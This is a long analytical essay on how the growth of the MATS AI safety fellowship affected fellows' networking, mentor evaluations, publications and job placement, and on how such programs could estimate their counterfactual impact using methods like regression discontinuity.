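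MATS measured this more directly by asking fellows in two cohorts of about 60 how many professional connections and potential collaborators they had. In summer 2023, the typical fellow gained 4.5 connections and the average fellow gained 5 potential collaborators. The standard deviations were 6.2 and 6.8, larger than the gains, so some fellows met many people and others hardly any. The next winter, the median gain was 5 for both, and remote fellows gained less than those who attended in person. Rocket and colleagues list a lack of collaborators among the career obstacles that shrank most over that winter.

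Even if all five potential collaborators were other fellows, they would make up only 8% of the rest of a cohort of 60. In a cohort of 120, a fellow would need to find ten to reach the same share. If fellows still found only five, they would have had more people to choose from but no more collaborators. Asking a larger cohort the same questions would show whether the number is closer to five or ten.

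A later survey, from the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents, who chose whether to take part. MATS gives no response rate. If it invited all of the roughly 446 people who had been fellows by then, about 28% responded. The summary in MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery* says alumni mostly credited connections and a stronger résumé, rather than skills. The table in *Where do MATS alumni go?* doesn't support this:

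| What alumni credited | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
| A stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from a mentor | 21 |
| Individual support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

Skills were mentioned 32 times, more than résumés, connections or references individually. The summary is right only if it refers to those three combined, which were mentioned 75 times. But references come from mentors, so the combined count is weak evidence about peers.

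Splitting this survey's answers by cohort could still show whether alumni of larger cohorts mention connections less often. MATS was able to match 106 of the respondents to a cohort, with 86 from cohorts of roughly 80 to 98 fellows and 20 from cohorts of about 60. Because so few respondents came from the smaller cohorts, the comparison would reveal only a large difference.

Surveys like these also count every connection equally, though a few may matter far more than the rest. Marius Hobbhahn, a fellow in the winter 2022–23 cohort of 58, later co-founded Apollo Research, an AI safety organization. In a testimonial for MATS, he said Apollo almost certainly wouldn't have existed without the program. Founders need to know and trust each other, and MATS let fellows get acquainted and watch each other's research progress without committing to anything. A larger cohort contains more potential co-founders,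 but the process Hobbhahn describes depends on repeated contact, which is harder to have with 119 people than with 57.

### How MATS divides its cohorts

When cohorts had about 60 fellows, MATS generally gave each mentor's stream its own office room but mixed the streams in housing and discussion groups. It wanted fellows to hear competing views, partly so that they wouldn't defer too much to their mentors. Some fellows collaborated across streams in summer 2023, and a few switched streams.

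This arrangement is a sensible response to growth. A fellow in a cohort of 120 can have a few close colleagues at work and a different group at home, and know many others slightly. But it worked best when streams were larger. With 15 mentors for 60 fellows, a fellow typically shared an office with several others from the same stream. The summer 2026 plan had only 1.2 fellows per mentor, so many fellows may have had no one else in their stream. MATS can seat related streams together, but it then has to organize the groups that streams used to provide automatically.

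Discussion groups became a weaker way to mix fellows even before the cohorts grew. In winter 2023–24, MATS placed fellows in weekly groups on AI strategy, and one fellow said the random assignment led them to talk with more of the cohort than they otherwise would have. But many fellows wanted fewer sessions, and MATS decided to make the groups opt-in. Opt-in groups waste less time, but they attract people who already share an interest.

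A second city divides a cohort more sharply. If 90 of 120 fellows are in Berkeley and 30 are in London, 2,700 of the 7,140 possible pairs, or 38%, are in different cities. Socially, the London fellows are in a program of 30 people, about the size of the summer 2022 cohort. Kidd told Haimes that MATS has added Washington, DC, as a third location. He also said MATS will pay for remote fellows to visit, even for just a week, ideally the first or last.

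The groups change again after the main program. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* describes separate seminars, workshops and networking events at the London and Berkeley extension offices. Someone who spent the main program in Berkeley may therefore lose daily contact with close collaborators as their project nears publication.

### One fellow's experience in a cohort of 87

*MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice* (2026) is Boyd Kane's account of his winter 2026 fellowship in Berkeley. The cohort had 87 fellows, but Kane writes mainly about those in Berkeley. He set out to get to know every fellow there in person, and by the third week he had memorized their names and spoken briefly with almost all of them. He recommends studying names and faces with flashcards for about two weeks before the program.

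His experience suggests that a fellow who makes an effort can get to know everyone in a cohort of this size, though a less determined fellow might know far fewer people.

Kane found even slight acquaintances useful. In conversation at dinner, he learned that other researchers were already pursuing two ideas he was considering, which saved him from two dead ends. This benefit can grow with the cohort, since a fellow doesn't need to know someone well to hear what their friends are working on. It also depends on people outside the cohort. Kane was surprised if he couldn't find an author of a given AI safety paper in MATS's Slack workspace, which gains members with every program even if cohorts stay the same size.

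But a fellow in a large cohort may know everyone's name and still mistake the habits of a few colleagues for the norm. Kane first wrote that most fellows worked 10 to 12 hours a day on weekdays. After talking to more of them, he added a note saying that most disagreed and thought he worked longer than average.

Streams also differed in how close their members were. Kane's mentors held a weekly meeting followed by lunch, and the team hiked and exercised together. He thought this was unusual at MATS. A fellow who works alone depends much more on the wider cohort than one in a close team, who may hardly notice how large the cohort is.

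Kane noticed that most fellows huddled together at outside events, and he advises against it. A larger cohort makes huddling easier, because there are always enough familiar people to talk to. It can also overwhelm the hosts. In winter 2023–24, some of the 63 fellows were dissatisfied with a lunch at FAR Labs, a shared office in Berkeley, because there were so many fellows for each person who worked there. A dinner with members of Constellation had the same problem to a lesser extent. It scored about a point higher than the previous program's dinner, and MATS attributed this mainly to holding it at Constellation's office, where there were more members to meet. These two events are the closest thing to direct evidence of how cohort size affects social life at MATS. A program with 120 fellows has to divide them among several events or find hosts with many more people.

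Kane's account is positive and doesn't report cliques or isolation, but people who enjoyed a program are more likely to write advice for future fellows. In the 2024 alumni survey, one respondent from the smaller cohorts said MATS had made them feel they had no place in the AI safety community, though they didn't blame MATS alone. Kane also credits much of his experience to Lighthaven, the Berkeley campus where his cohort worked, and says future cohorts won't be there. If fellows in later cohorts know fewer people, the change of venue could be the reason.

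MATS has tried to prevent some of these problems. Its community manager, for example, has organized outings for fellows from underrepresented backgrounds. Kidd believes a good community health policy has helped MATS avoid trouble, but he gave no figures for complaints or conflicts. In summer 2023, some fellows said they had asked the manager to check on someone they were worried about. Fellows can only do this if they notice that someone is struggling, which is less certain when each of them knows a small share of the cohort.

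### From strategy to experiments

In his November 2025 exchange with Habryka, Kidd said the average fellow now spends much more time on machine learning experiments than on reading about AI safety strategy, compared with three years earlier. The timing suggests that cohort size wasn't the main cause. MATS described winter 2023–24 as its most empirical cohort up to then, and it had 63 fellows, compared with 58 the winter before. The low interest in strategy sessions, which Kidd also mentioned, likewise appeared before MATS had a cohort of 90. In the training before summer 2023, about a quarter of participants attended none of the four discussions of a general AI safety course, though some mentors had told them to give the course low priority. The following winter, the median fellow attended four of the seven strategy discussions, and more than half would have preferred fewer.

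Changes in mentors are a more likely cause. Fellows mostly work on what their mentors work on, and Kidd agrees that more mentors now look mainly for people who can carry out research. Growth may have contributed indirectly, if MATS could find new mentors for experimental work more easily than for theory. In that case, a program that recruited different mentors could grow without the same shift in culture. Admissions may also have contributed.

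Experiments have become easier to run as well. Before he joined MATS, Kane had never used a GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI models. He was soon running 32 of them for half an hour at a time, with an AI coding assistant writing much of the code. With these tools, a fellow would probably run more experiments regardless of cohort size.

Two other participants in the 2025 discussion pointed to incentives. A mentor who had looked through the posters at a recent symposium thought most of the projects were fairly shallow, and said that fellows' careers benefit most from work that others can easily judge. Another commenter suspected that competition for extension funding kept fellows away from strategy sessions. If so, growth would make this worse only by making extensions harder to get, which it doesn't seem to have done. MATS accepted 76% of extension applicants after summer 2023, and the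 rate has stayed close to that since, though competition for jobs may have changed more.

An experimental culture can coexist with concern about where AI is heading. Kane's cohort could take part in a four-hour war game about AI and hear talks by people who study its long-term risks. He says he came away feeling the prospect of human-level AI much more strongly, which motivated him to work hard.

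The number of fellows may matter more for what Kidd calls "Connectors", people who originate new research directions. He thinks their share of the cohort has fallen as the program has grown, but that their number has generally risen because MATS selects mentors partly for the variety of their research. Kidd gave no counts, but the claim is arithmetically plausible. The cohort grew from 31 fellows in summer 2022 to 98 in summer 2025, so the share of Connectors could have fallen by about two thirds without reducing their number. Habryka doubts that Kidd's categories capture anything important.

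A rising number of Connectors would help the field, but a fellow's own experience depends more on the share of Connectors in the cohort. Suppose 6 of the 31 fellows in 2022 were Connectors, and 10 of the 98 in 2025. A fellow who isn't a Connector and has ten close contacts, chosen at random, would have had about two Connectors among those contacts in 2022 and one in 2025. Fellows who seek out Connectors would do better in the larger cohort, which has enough of them to form a reading group. Other fellows would meet fewer Connectors in an ordinary week.

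## Whether ratings and results changed as cohorts grew

If mentors have less time for each fellow, or a program admits lower-ranked applicants, the fellows' research should suffer. Mentor evaluations are the most direct evidence of whether this has happened. MATS averages each fellow's ratings for domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and alignment with the program's mission.

### Mentor evaluations in four cohorts

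MATS has published a summary of these scores for four consecutive cohorts.

| Cohort | Fellows | Evaluations | Average | Middle half of scores | Share at 8 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 (6.0) | about 90 | 95 | 7.20 | 6.38 to 8.12 | 22% |
| Winter 2024–25 (7.0) | 77 | 76 | 7.34 | 6.50 to 8.00 | 33% |
| Summer 2025 (8.0) | 98 | 106 | 7.16 | 6.56 to 7.75 | 25% |
| Winter 2026 (9.0) | 87 | 93 | 7.52 | 6.75 to 8.25 | 40% |

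MATS calls the scores "remarkably stable" and says the share at 8 or higher stays around 25% to 35%. The averages are close together, but the shares for winter 2026 (40%) and summer 2024 (22%) are outside that range. The summer 2024 figure is probably a mistake, because if a quarter of that cohort scored 8.12 or more, at least a quarter must have scored 8 or more.

Winter 2026 looks somewhat better than the cohort before it. If the evaluations were independent, chance would produce a gap as large as the one between 25% and 40% only about 2% of the time, but they aren't, because some mentors rate several fellows. The share of fellows scoring 8 or higher also exaggerates small changes, because many fellows score close to 8. In winter 2024–25, at least six of the 76 scores were exactly 8.

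These figures barely test the effect of cohort size. All four cohorts had between 77 and 98 fellows, so they don't cover the growth from 31 fellows in 2022 or the planned increase to 120. When MATS compiled *MATS fellow selection* in May 2026, it had no evaluations for the summer 2026 cohort. The last of the four cohorts was also slightly smaller than the first, which weakens MATS's suggestion that keeping the same ratings while cohorts grew is a kind of improvement.

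Within this narrow range, the two smaller cohorts had higher average ratings than the two larger ones. With only four cohorts, that would happen by chance one time in six, so it is very weak evidence that size lowers ratings.

A modest decline in quality would be hard to detect in the mentor scores. In the earlier admissions model, doubling a cohort from 60 to 120 lowers average quality by 0.14 standard deviations. Judging by the spread in the table, one standard deviation in mentor scores is about 1.1 points, so doubling the cohort would lower the average score by less than 0.2 points if the scores tracked quality perfectly. The average changed by 0.14, 0.18 and 0.36 points between these cohorts without any doubling. Detecting a drop this small reliably would take more than 600 evaluations from cohorts of each size. The scores make a collapse in quality unlikely, but they are compatible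 with the modest decline the model predicts.

Mentors also rated an earlier, smaller cohort of 63 MATS fellows halfway through winter 2023–24. The average ratings were 7.4 for technical depth, 6.9 for breadth of knowledge, 7.2 for research taste and 7.0 for theory of change, which is an account of how the research would reduce risk. These average 7.1, slightly below all the later scores. The questions were different, so this doesn't show that later fellows were better, but it also isn't evidence that they were worse.

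### Changes in who gives the ratings

If mentors rate fellows against others in the same cohort, the average rating will stay about the same every year, however good the cohort is. Mentors also use the scale differently. After summer 2023, one mentor said he had given 7s and 8s to fellows he was excited about and felt bad giving a 9 or 10 unless it was obviously justified.

The mix of mentors can change a cohort's average rating even if the fellows stay the same. In winter 2023–24, mentors at the companies building the largest AI models rated their fellows' commitment to reducing AI risk at 7.3 on average, while other mentors rated theirs at 8.0. MATS thought the company mentors were probably stricter and also had less committed fellows. If strictness accounted for the whole gap, raising the share of fellows with company mentors by 30 percentage points would lower the cohort's average by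 about 0.2 points, more than the predicted effect of doubling the cohort.

Other things changed along with the mentors. MATS added some central review of applications for winter 2026, the cohort with the highest ratings. Fellows in that cohort also had better AI coding assistants than fellows in 2024, which probably helped them finish more experiments. MATS attributes much of the variation in performance to what happens after admission, such as the project and the fit with the mentor. A better match between fellows and mentors could raise ratings even if the fellows' underlying ability fell.

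Mentors also know that their evaluations help decide who gets an extension, so a mentor who wants to keep working with a fellow has a reason to rate them generously.

Questions with an outside standard would be less vulnerable to these problems. In winter 2023–24, MATS asked mentors what each fellow could probably achieve within a year if they wanted to. Of the 56 fellows evaluated, mentors thought 43 could publish a first-author paper at a top conference, 23 could get an offer from an AI company's safety team, and 9 could found a new research organization. These are still guesses, and the standard for a top conference or a job offer may shift. But MATS could ask the same questions about a cohort of 120 and later check the answers against what the fellows did.

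### Four ratings or one overall impression

MATS's *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* examines how strongly the four ratings correlate. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the combination of ratings that accounts for the most variation between fellows. If the ratings were unrelated, the best combination would account for about 25% of this variation. It accounted for 62%, 60%, 66% and 69% in the four cohorts, which implies a typical correlation of 0.5 to 0.6 between two ratings.

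MATS interprets this as a halo effect, in which a mentor's general impression of a fellow influences their rating of each specific quality. Another possible explanation is that fellows who are good at research tend to know more about AI safety. Ratings of fellows with two mentors could help distinguish these explanations, because one mentor's general impression can't directly influence the other's ratings. If the halo effect is strong, a fellow's skill and mission ratings should agree much more closely when they come from the same mentor than when they come from different mentors.

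The ratings aren't entirely interchangeable, though. A second combination of them accounts for another 21% to 23% of the variation, more than the 10% to 15% that MATS gives in its written conclusions. This could reflect a real difference between, say, technical skill and interest in the mission, which fits the earlier finding that fellows with high coding scores had lower mission ratings.

The published average combines separate ratings, so it could hide a change relevant to the dispute between Kidd and Habryka over MATS's standard. Suppose ratings for research execution rose by half a point over several cohorts and ratings for safety knowledge fell by half a point. The average wouldn't change, even though the program had moved in the direction that worries Habryka. The high correlations don't rule this out, because they describe differences between fellows in the same cohort, not between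 cohorts. Publishing the average of each rating separately would be more useful than any further analysis of the combined score.

MATS has a second measure of performance, the score reviewers give each fellow's research plan. MATS's *D6 — Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports that these scores correlate only weakly with mentors' scores, at 0.23 in winter 2024–25, 0.11 in summer 2025 and 0.06 in winter 2026. The plan scores also have almost no relationship with whether a fellow later publishes. A good plan may require different abilities from a good project, or the scores may be mostly noise.

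Average plan scores rose as the program grew, from 74 out of 100 in summer 2023, with 60 fellows, to 79.8 in summer 2025, with 98. The increase is at most mild evidence against a decline. MATS warns against comparing raw scores between cohorts because it has changed the grading criteria. Some fellows in summer 2023 also put little effort into the plan because they didn't intend to apply for an extension or already had funding.

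### Publications

Publication records don't depend on a mentor's opinion, but they take time to build up. MATS lists each alumnus under the last program they attended and treats the extension as a separate program, so the published rates split each cohort into people who stopped after the main program and people who continued. The last column below recombines the two groups.

| Cohort | People in the data | Published, main program only | Published, with extension | Published, whole cohort |
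|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 51 | 54% | 76% | 65% |
| Summer 2024 | 75 | 62% | 94% | 76% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 73 | 70% | 80% | 77% |
| Summer 2025 | 96 | 48% | 63% | 59% |
| Winter 2026 | 87 | 14% | not yet listed | 14% |

The winter 2026 cohort has the lowest figure in the table, 14%, but its fellows had only about six months to publish, according to MATS, so the figure doesn't show whether the cohort was worse. If the program began in January, as MATS's winter programs usually do, they had less than five months, because the analysis dates from May 10.

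Comparing that 14% with the 94% for the summer 2024 extension group would be especially misleading. MATS selected the members of the extension group, who also had far more time and months of extra funding to finish their papers. The 14% covers the whole winter 2026 cohort, including people who had not yet started an extension.

The summer 2025 cohort gives an idea of how much publication rates rise with time. Its main program ended on August 22, 2025, according to MATS. MATS's breakdown implies that 12 of the cohort's 33 respondents (36%) reported a publication in the alumni survey from the third quarter of that year. By May 2026, 59% of the cohort had a publication in MATS's records. The two figures come from different sources and cover different sets of people, but successful alumni were more likely to answer the survey, so the true increase may have been larger.

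Of the five cohorts, only the first three had been out of the main program for more than a year by May 2026. The share of fellows who published rose from 65% in the first cohort to 76% and 77% in the second and third, which were both larger. So there is no sign that growth reduced this share, at least up to about 90 fellows. But the increase may only reflect how returning fellows are counted. MATS had 63 fellows in winter 2023–24, but the data for that cohort includes only 51. Anyone who returned for a later program is counted under that program, along with their earlier papers, which lowers the rate for older cohorts and raises it for newer ones.

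A publication rate also counts authors rather than papers, so a program could raise its rate by encouraging collaboration, without producing more research. If four fellows write a paper together, all four have a publication. Some mentors also tell fellows to put less weight on output, and to change projects often so that they learn to judge which ideas are promising. A cohort with many such mentors would publish less without necessarily being worse.

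The totals on MATS's recruitment pages are even less informative about cohort size. MATS reported more than 115 papers with over 5,200 citations in autumn 2025, and more than 215 publications with over 17,000 citations a year later. These totals can only go up, since each cohort adds to them and older alumni continue to publish. The fairest comparison would be the share of each cohort that published within a fixed period, such as a year after the main program, so that older cohorts do not benefit from having had more time to publish.

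### Satisfaction

Fellows' overall ratings of MATS have risen slightly. In summer 2023, the 60 fellows rated their likelihood of recommending MATS to a friend or colleague at 8.9 out of 10 on average. For winter 2023–24, with 63 fellows, MATS reports an average of 9.2 on the same question. For summer 2025, with 98 fellows, MATS reports an average program rating of 9.4 and a median of 10.

The last figure, 9.4, may not be comparable with the earlier ones. Kidd also describes it as a rating of the program, and neither he nor MATS gives the wording of the question or the number of respondents. Someone can think a program was excellent and still hesitate to recommend it to a friend who would have to leave a job.

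If the questions were the same across cohorts, the ratings would be good evidence that fellows didn't enjoy the program less when the cohort was 50% larger. They would be weaker evidence about the program's quality, because later fellows had larger computing budgets and probably more staff support, which could make up for any disadvantage of a larger cohort. Also, when at least half of the respondents give a 10, further improvements hardly change the average, which depends mostly on how many people were unhappy.

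### Jobs in the field

MATS also reports what share of its alumni work in AI safety. In late 2025, Kidd put it at 80% for alumni from before 2025. MATS repeated this figure and cutoff in a recruitment notice for summer 2026, but gave "about 80%" for alumni in general in another announcement for that program. By autumn 2026, MATS's application page gave 75% for alumni from before 2026.

None of these pages explains how MATS calculated its figure or what it assumed about alumni it couldn't trace. Based on the cohort sizes given earlier, roughly 300 people finished before 2025 and another 175 during 2025. If the rate for the earlier group had stayed at 80%, an overall rate of 75% would mean about 66% of the 2025 alumni were working in the field.

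That would be a large drop, and it would coincide with MATS's largest cohort up to then. But there are several other possible explanations:

- The older alumni may no longer be at 80%, because some of them have left the field. If their rate fell to 75%, the 2025 alumni could be at 75% too.
- The 2025 alumni may have had less time to find jobs. If MATS made its count early in 2026, most of the summer 2025 fellows were still in their extensions. If it did so in the autumn, they had had about a year since the main program, much like the newest alumni in the older figure, and a lack of time would explain little.
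- Jobs may have become harder to get because more people were applying for them, including graduates of other fellowships.
- MATS may have changed its definition. The earlier figure was for people working "directly" in AI safety or security, and the later one was for people working in "AI alignment, transparency, and security".

About five months after the 2024 extension ended, 61% of the 18 people who responded to a MATS follow-up were working full-time on AI safety, 22% were doing some safety-related work, and 17% had no job. The placement rate is therefore 61% or 83%, depending on whether doing some safety-related work counts. That difference is much larger than the one between 80% and 75%. With 18 respondents, even the 61% could easily be off by 20 percentage points.

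The 2025 alumni survey also covered employers, but those results are hard to believe. In the table in MATS's analysis, all 18 respondents from the summer 2025 extension work at a leading AI company, and 94% of them work at an AI safety organization. Some people could fit both descriptions, but probably not nearly all. MATS's written summary also gives a lower range for safety organizations than the table. These columns can't show whether placement changed from one cohort to the next.

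A larger cohort could produce more placements even at a lower placement rate. For example, if 80% of a cohort of 60 found work in the field, 48 people would have jobs, but if 66% of a cohort of 98 did, about 65 would.

### The average fellow and the best fellows

The difference between averages and totals matters even more if a few people produce most of the results. MATS has said it expects most of its impact to come from its most promising fellows. After summer 2023, its staff thought it plausible that the top one to five fellows in a cohort of 60 produced most of the impact. Someone who has rated hundreds of applicants for courses like those of ML4Good, which trains people entering AI safety, reported a rough impression that the best three participants in a group of 15 often had more impact than the other 12 combined.

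An example with invented numbers illustrates what this would mean for a growing program. Suppose an outstanding fellow produces 100 units of value. A cohort of 60 has three outstanding fellows, and the other 57 produce 2 units each. The program then adds 60 somewhat weaker fellows, who produce 1 unit each unless they turn out to be outstanding.

| Cohort | Outstanding fellows | Total value | Average per fellow |
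|---|---|---|---|
| 60 fellows | 3 | 414 | 6.9 |
| 120, with no outstanding fellows among those added | 3 | 474 | 4.0 |
| 120, with one among those added | 4 | 573 | 4.8 |
| 120, with three among those added | 6 | 771 | 6.4 |

The average falls and the total rises in all three larger cohorts. But the total rises by only 14% if none of the added fellows is outstanding, and by 86% if three are. The case for a larger cohort therefore depends heavily on whether a program can recognize outstanding fellows in advance.

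The two pieces of evidence on this point conflict. The person who described ML4Good's participants couldn't remember anyone from the bottom tenth of those admitted ending up in the top tenth. If MATS's admissions work equally well, its added places will rarely go to outstanding people. But when a senior researcher looked back at earlier ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers, the two who had done best had originally been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". This suggests that a smaller program would reject some outstanding people. Both pieces of evidence are the judgments of individuals, and people who choose participants may not notice how often they were wrong.

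The example also assumes that adding people does no harm to the first 60 fellows. If the three outstanding fellows produced 20% less because they got less of their mentors' time, the program would lose 60 units. That would cancel the whole gain if none of the added fellows were outstanding.

Mentor evaluations are poorly suited to detecting any of this. The scale stops at ten, so someone who goes on to found an important organization can score only two or three points more than a typical fellow. A rating of 8 or higher doesn't identify exceptional people either, since up to 40% of a cohort receives one.

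The spread of the scores is a little more informative. The middle half of the summer 2025 cohort fell within 1.2 points, compared with 1.7 points a year earlier, which is consistent with the returning fellow's impression of that cohort. But the spread was back to 1.5 points in winter 2026, and this measure leaves out the top and bottom quarters of each cohort, the people who matter most here.

Counts of rare achievements would be more relevant, but they are small. MATS says that 10% of its alumni from before 2025, or about 30 people, have co-founded AI safety start-ups that are still active. It hasn't broken this figure down by cohort, and recent fellows have had little time to start anything.

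Chance would also make the cohorts look more different than they were. Suppose each of 60 fellows has a 5% chance of being outstanding. Cohorts would average three outstanding fellows, but about one in five would have at most one, and nearly as many would have five or more. With the numbers from the example, a cohort with one outstanding fellow produces 218 units and a cohort with five produces 610, even though the program selected and trained them in the same way. Comparing one cohort of 60 with one cohort of 120 would therefore reveal very little about the effect of cohort size.

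MATS therefore needs to follow many cohorts for several years. Kidd has said that MATS is working on an updated analysis of its impact, which is still unpublished. In September 2026, MATS's *Impact Analyst* (2026) advertised for someone to collect data on fellows' careers and research, and described MATS's understanding of its own impact as "more qualitative than it should be". The analyst will study questions such as how much the marginal fellow contributes and how fast MATS should grow. The job starts by December 1, 2026, when MATS will already be finishing its first autumn program and preparing for the next winter cohort.

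## What one more fellow adds to the field

Most people who finish MATS go on to work in AI safety, but some of them would have done so without it. An extra place in a cohort adds a researcher to the field only if both of these are true:

- The fellow would not have entered the field without the place.
- The job they get would not have gone to someone equally good.

If the fellow would have found a job in the field anyway, the fellowship at most got them there sooner. If another applicant would have done the job just as well, the fellowship changed who holds the job without adding a researcher to the field.

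A formula combines the two conditions. Let d be how much getting the place raises a person's chance of working in the field. Let f be the share of the resulting jobs that would otherwise have stayed empty.

researchers added per extra place = d × f

The table shows how many extra places it takes to add one researcher if 75% of fellows end up in the field, which is MATS's latest placement figure. The other percentages are invented.

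| Share who would have entered the field anyway | Every job would have stayed empty | Half would have | One in ten would have |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 5 places | 10 places | 50 places |
| 65% | 10 places | 20 places | 100 places |
| 70% | 20 places | 40 places | 200 places |

A place costs about $71,000, including a typical share of extension costs. Each added researcher therefore costs $355,000 using the top left figure and $1.4 million using the center figure.

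The formula sometimes underestimates what a fellow adds. If the job would have gone to someone weaker, the field still gains the difference in quality. Fellows also do research during the program, and those who found organizations create jobs that didn't exist before. But no program has published an estimate of either d or f, so nobody knows which part of the table applies.

### What programs publish about their own effect

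In 2026, an evaluation specialist audited 17 AI safety programs, including MATS, SPAR, ARENA, LASR Labs, Astra and AI Safety Camp. She had no ties to any of them. She used AI to find each program's claims, then checked every figure against the program's own pages.

| What the program publishes | Programs out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group of any kind | 0 |
| Measures of success chosen before the cohort began | 0 |
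| The full cost of each successful outcome | 1 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Cautions about method beside the main figure | 2 |

The evidence behind the programs' claims varies a lot. BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, has raised $35 million and says 25% of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months. It doesn't define the term or say how many graduates it counted. The Talos Fellowship, which trains people for policy work, gives its numbers (58 of 83 alumni), but only in an appeal for donations.

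AI Safety Camp was the only one of the 17 programs to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full, though it has one of the smallest budgets. The auditor concluded that the programs with the most money shared the fewest details. Kidd replied that the camp probably commissioned the assessment because it was struggling to raise money, and that better-funded programs had less reason to. He may well be right, and if so, funders could get better evidence by asking for it.

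ML4Good wasn't among the 17, but it responded to the audit by publishing an assessment it had written for a funding application. The assessment includes a response rate and a full cost per outcome. ML4Good has no comparison group yet either, but it says it aims to follow up rejected applicants from its next cohort.

Programs that try to measure what would have happened without them do it by asking participants. In MATS's 2024 survey of alumni, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. The combined figure is hard to use because respondents who answer "possibly" are claiming very little. Another 10% said MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months.

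The auditor found it more revealing that about a third of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. People that motivated are likely to enter the field on their own, so she suspected that MATS might be measuring how well it selects people and reporting this as the effect of the program. She could be right, but someone willing to work without pay may still need a mentor to become employable.

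### Comparing people on either side of the cutoff

Programs could estimate d from records they already have. The auditor proposed a regression discontinuity design, which researchers use when a score determines who receives something. People just above the cutoff and people just below it should be nearly alike, except that one group got a place. For a fellowship, the method has five steps:

1. The program chooses its measure of success before anyone looks at the data. The auditor suggests working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the admissions decision, with publications as a secondary measure.
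2. An analyst takes the application scores from a past round and finds the score that separated offers from rejections.
3. Someone looks up what people on both sides of the cutoff are doing now, using public sources such as LinkedIn and conference proceedings. Ideally, this person doesn't know who got in.
4. The analyst fits one line to the results of the people below the cutoff and another to the results of those above it. Both lines may slope upward, since stronger applicants tend to do better with or without a place.
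5. The gap between the two lines at the cutoff is the estimated effect of a place.

With Y for success, S for the score and c for the cutoff, the estimate is:

d = (average Y for S just above c) − (average Y for S just below c)

If 75% of the people just above the cutoff are working in the field and 55% of those just below it are, d is 20 percentage points.

This estimate applies to the marginal fellow. As the auditor noted, it can help a funder decide whether a program should accept 70 people instead of 60, but it can't establish whether the program should exist, because it doesn't measure what the program does for its strongest fellows. Noise in application scores improves the estimate by making narrowly rejected applicants a fairer comparison group.

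MATS would be harder to study than this outline suggests because it has no single cutoff. Each stream ranks its own applicants, so an analyst would have to align many short lists at their cutoffs and compare the last applicants to receive offers with the first on the waiting list.

Many near misses also become fellows later or elsewhere. MATS now runs three cohorts a year, so someone it rejects in July could be a fellow in January. Others join a different program, which can pay more. Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026* lists a stipend of $3,850 a week for American fellows at Anthropic, more than three times what MATS pays. A comparison with near misses would therefore measure how much more a MATS place is worth than the person's next best option. That is the right measure for an applicant, but a measure of the value to the field would also have to count whoever would otherwise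 have had the near miss's place at the other program.

Żurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, reports from her unpublished research that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. Someone who rates applicants for ML4Good gave the example of a program with room for 25 people that finds only 15 of its 100 applicants meet its standard, and runs with 15. An analyst can use a fixed standard as the cutoff just as easily as a fixed number of places. But such a program wouldn't grow if a donor paid for more places. To grow, it would have to lower its standard or find better applicants.

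The method also can't show whether a fellow's job would otherwise have gone to someone equally good. Suppose 100 fellows and 100 near misses compete for 130 jobs, and 75 of the fellows and 55 of the near misses are hired. The estimated effect is 20 percentage points. But without the program, the same 200 people might still have filled all 130 jobs, with 65 from each group. A place in the program would then have greatly improved a person's chance of being hired without making the field any larger.

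Using application data to study applicants' careers also raises a legal problem, because they supplied their details for an admissions decision. The auditor thinks programs would need either new consent from past applicants or a documented legal basis for using the data, and should ask for permission on future application forms.

### How many people a study would need

A simple comparison of two groups needs roughly this many people in each:

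n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of each group working in the field. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

A discontinuity design needs more people, because it estimates each group's result at the end of a fitted line, where the line is least certain. It needs four times as many if scores are spread evenly on each side of the cutoff and the true relationship is a straight line.

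| Share in the field, with and without a place | Simple comparison, per group | Discontinuity design, per group |
|---|---|---|
| 75% and 55% | about 85 | about 340 |
| 75% and 65% | about 325 | about 1,300 |
| 75% and 70% | about 1,250 | about 5,000 |

MATS has about 300 fellows a year. If a quarter of them are close enough to the cutoff to be useful, collecting 340 such fellows would take four and a half years, even if the true effect were as large as 20 points. Most other programs are much smaller. LASR Labs, for example, has 12 to 16 fellows in a cohort.

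Programs would therefore have to pool their data, as the auditor recommends. She accepts that a pooled study couldn't isolate the effect of any single program. It would also combine very different programs, and a full-time place with a stipend in Berkeley may change a career more than a part-time online project. Application scores aren't comparable between programs, or perhaps even between two rounds of the same program if the reviewers have changed. An analyst could handle this by measuring each score's distance from that round's cutoff.

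A study that is too small could do harm by leading readers to conclude that the program doesn't work when it does. With 50 people in each group, even a simple comparison would miss a real 20-point effect more than four times in ten.

### The case against a comparison group

In a long response to the audit, Kidd mainly argued that MATS exists to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, even if some would have entered the field without it. On this view, a fellow who would have entered a year later still counts as a success. He cited Jesse Hoogland of the research organization Timaeus, who thought its research agenda would probably have emerged without MATS, but more than a year later.

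How much acceleration matters depends on how far ahead one looks. Suppose a fellowship place raises a person's chance of working in the field from 55% to 75%, and that people who would have entered anyway start six months sooner. Over the next five years, the extra chance of entering adds 1.0 years of research, and the earlier start adds about 0.28. Over one year, they add 0.20 and 0.28. Kidd believes the world probably has only a few years until AI matches human abilities in general, which makes the earlier start matter more. Someone who expects decades of work ahead should care mainly about whether fellows would have entered the field without the program.

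The auditor pointed out that a study could also measure acceleration by recording how long each person took to get a first job in the field, instead of checking once at 18 months. If fellows start work after nine months and near misses after 15, a check at 18 months would show no difference between them.

Kidd's other objections were mostly to randomization. A commenter with a background in global health had suggested that MATS choose fellows at random from among its best applicants for one admissions round. Kidd answered that every cohort matters when time is short, that volunteer mentors insist on choosing their own fellows, and that a weaker fellow could waste a top mentor's time.

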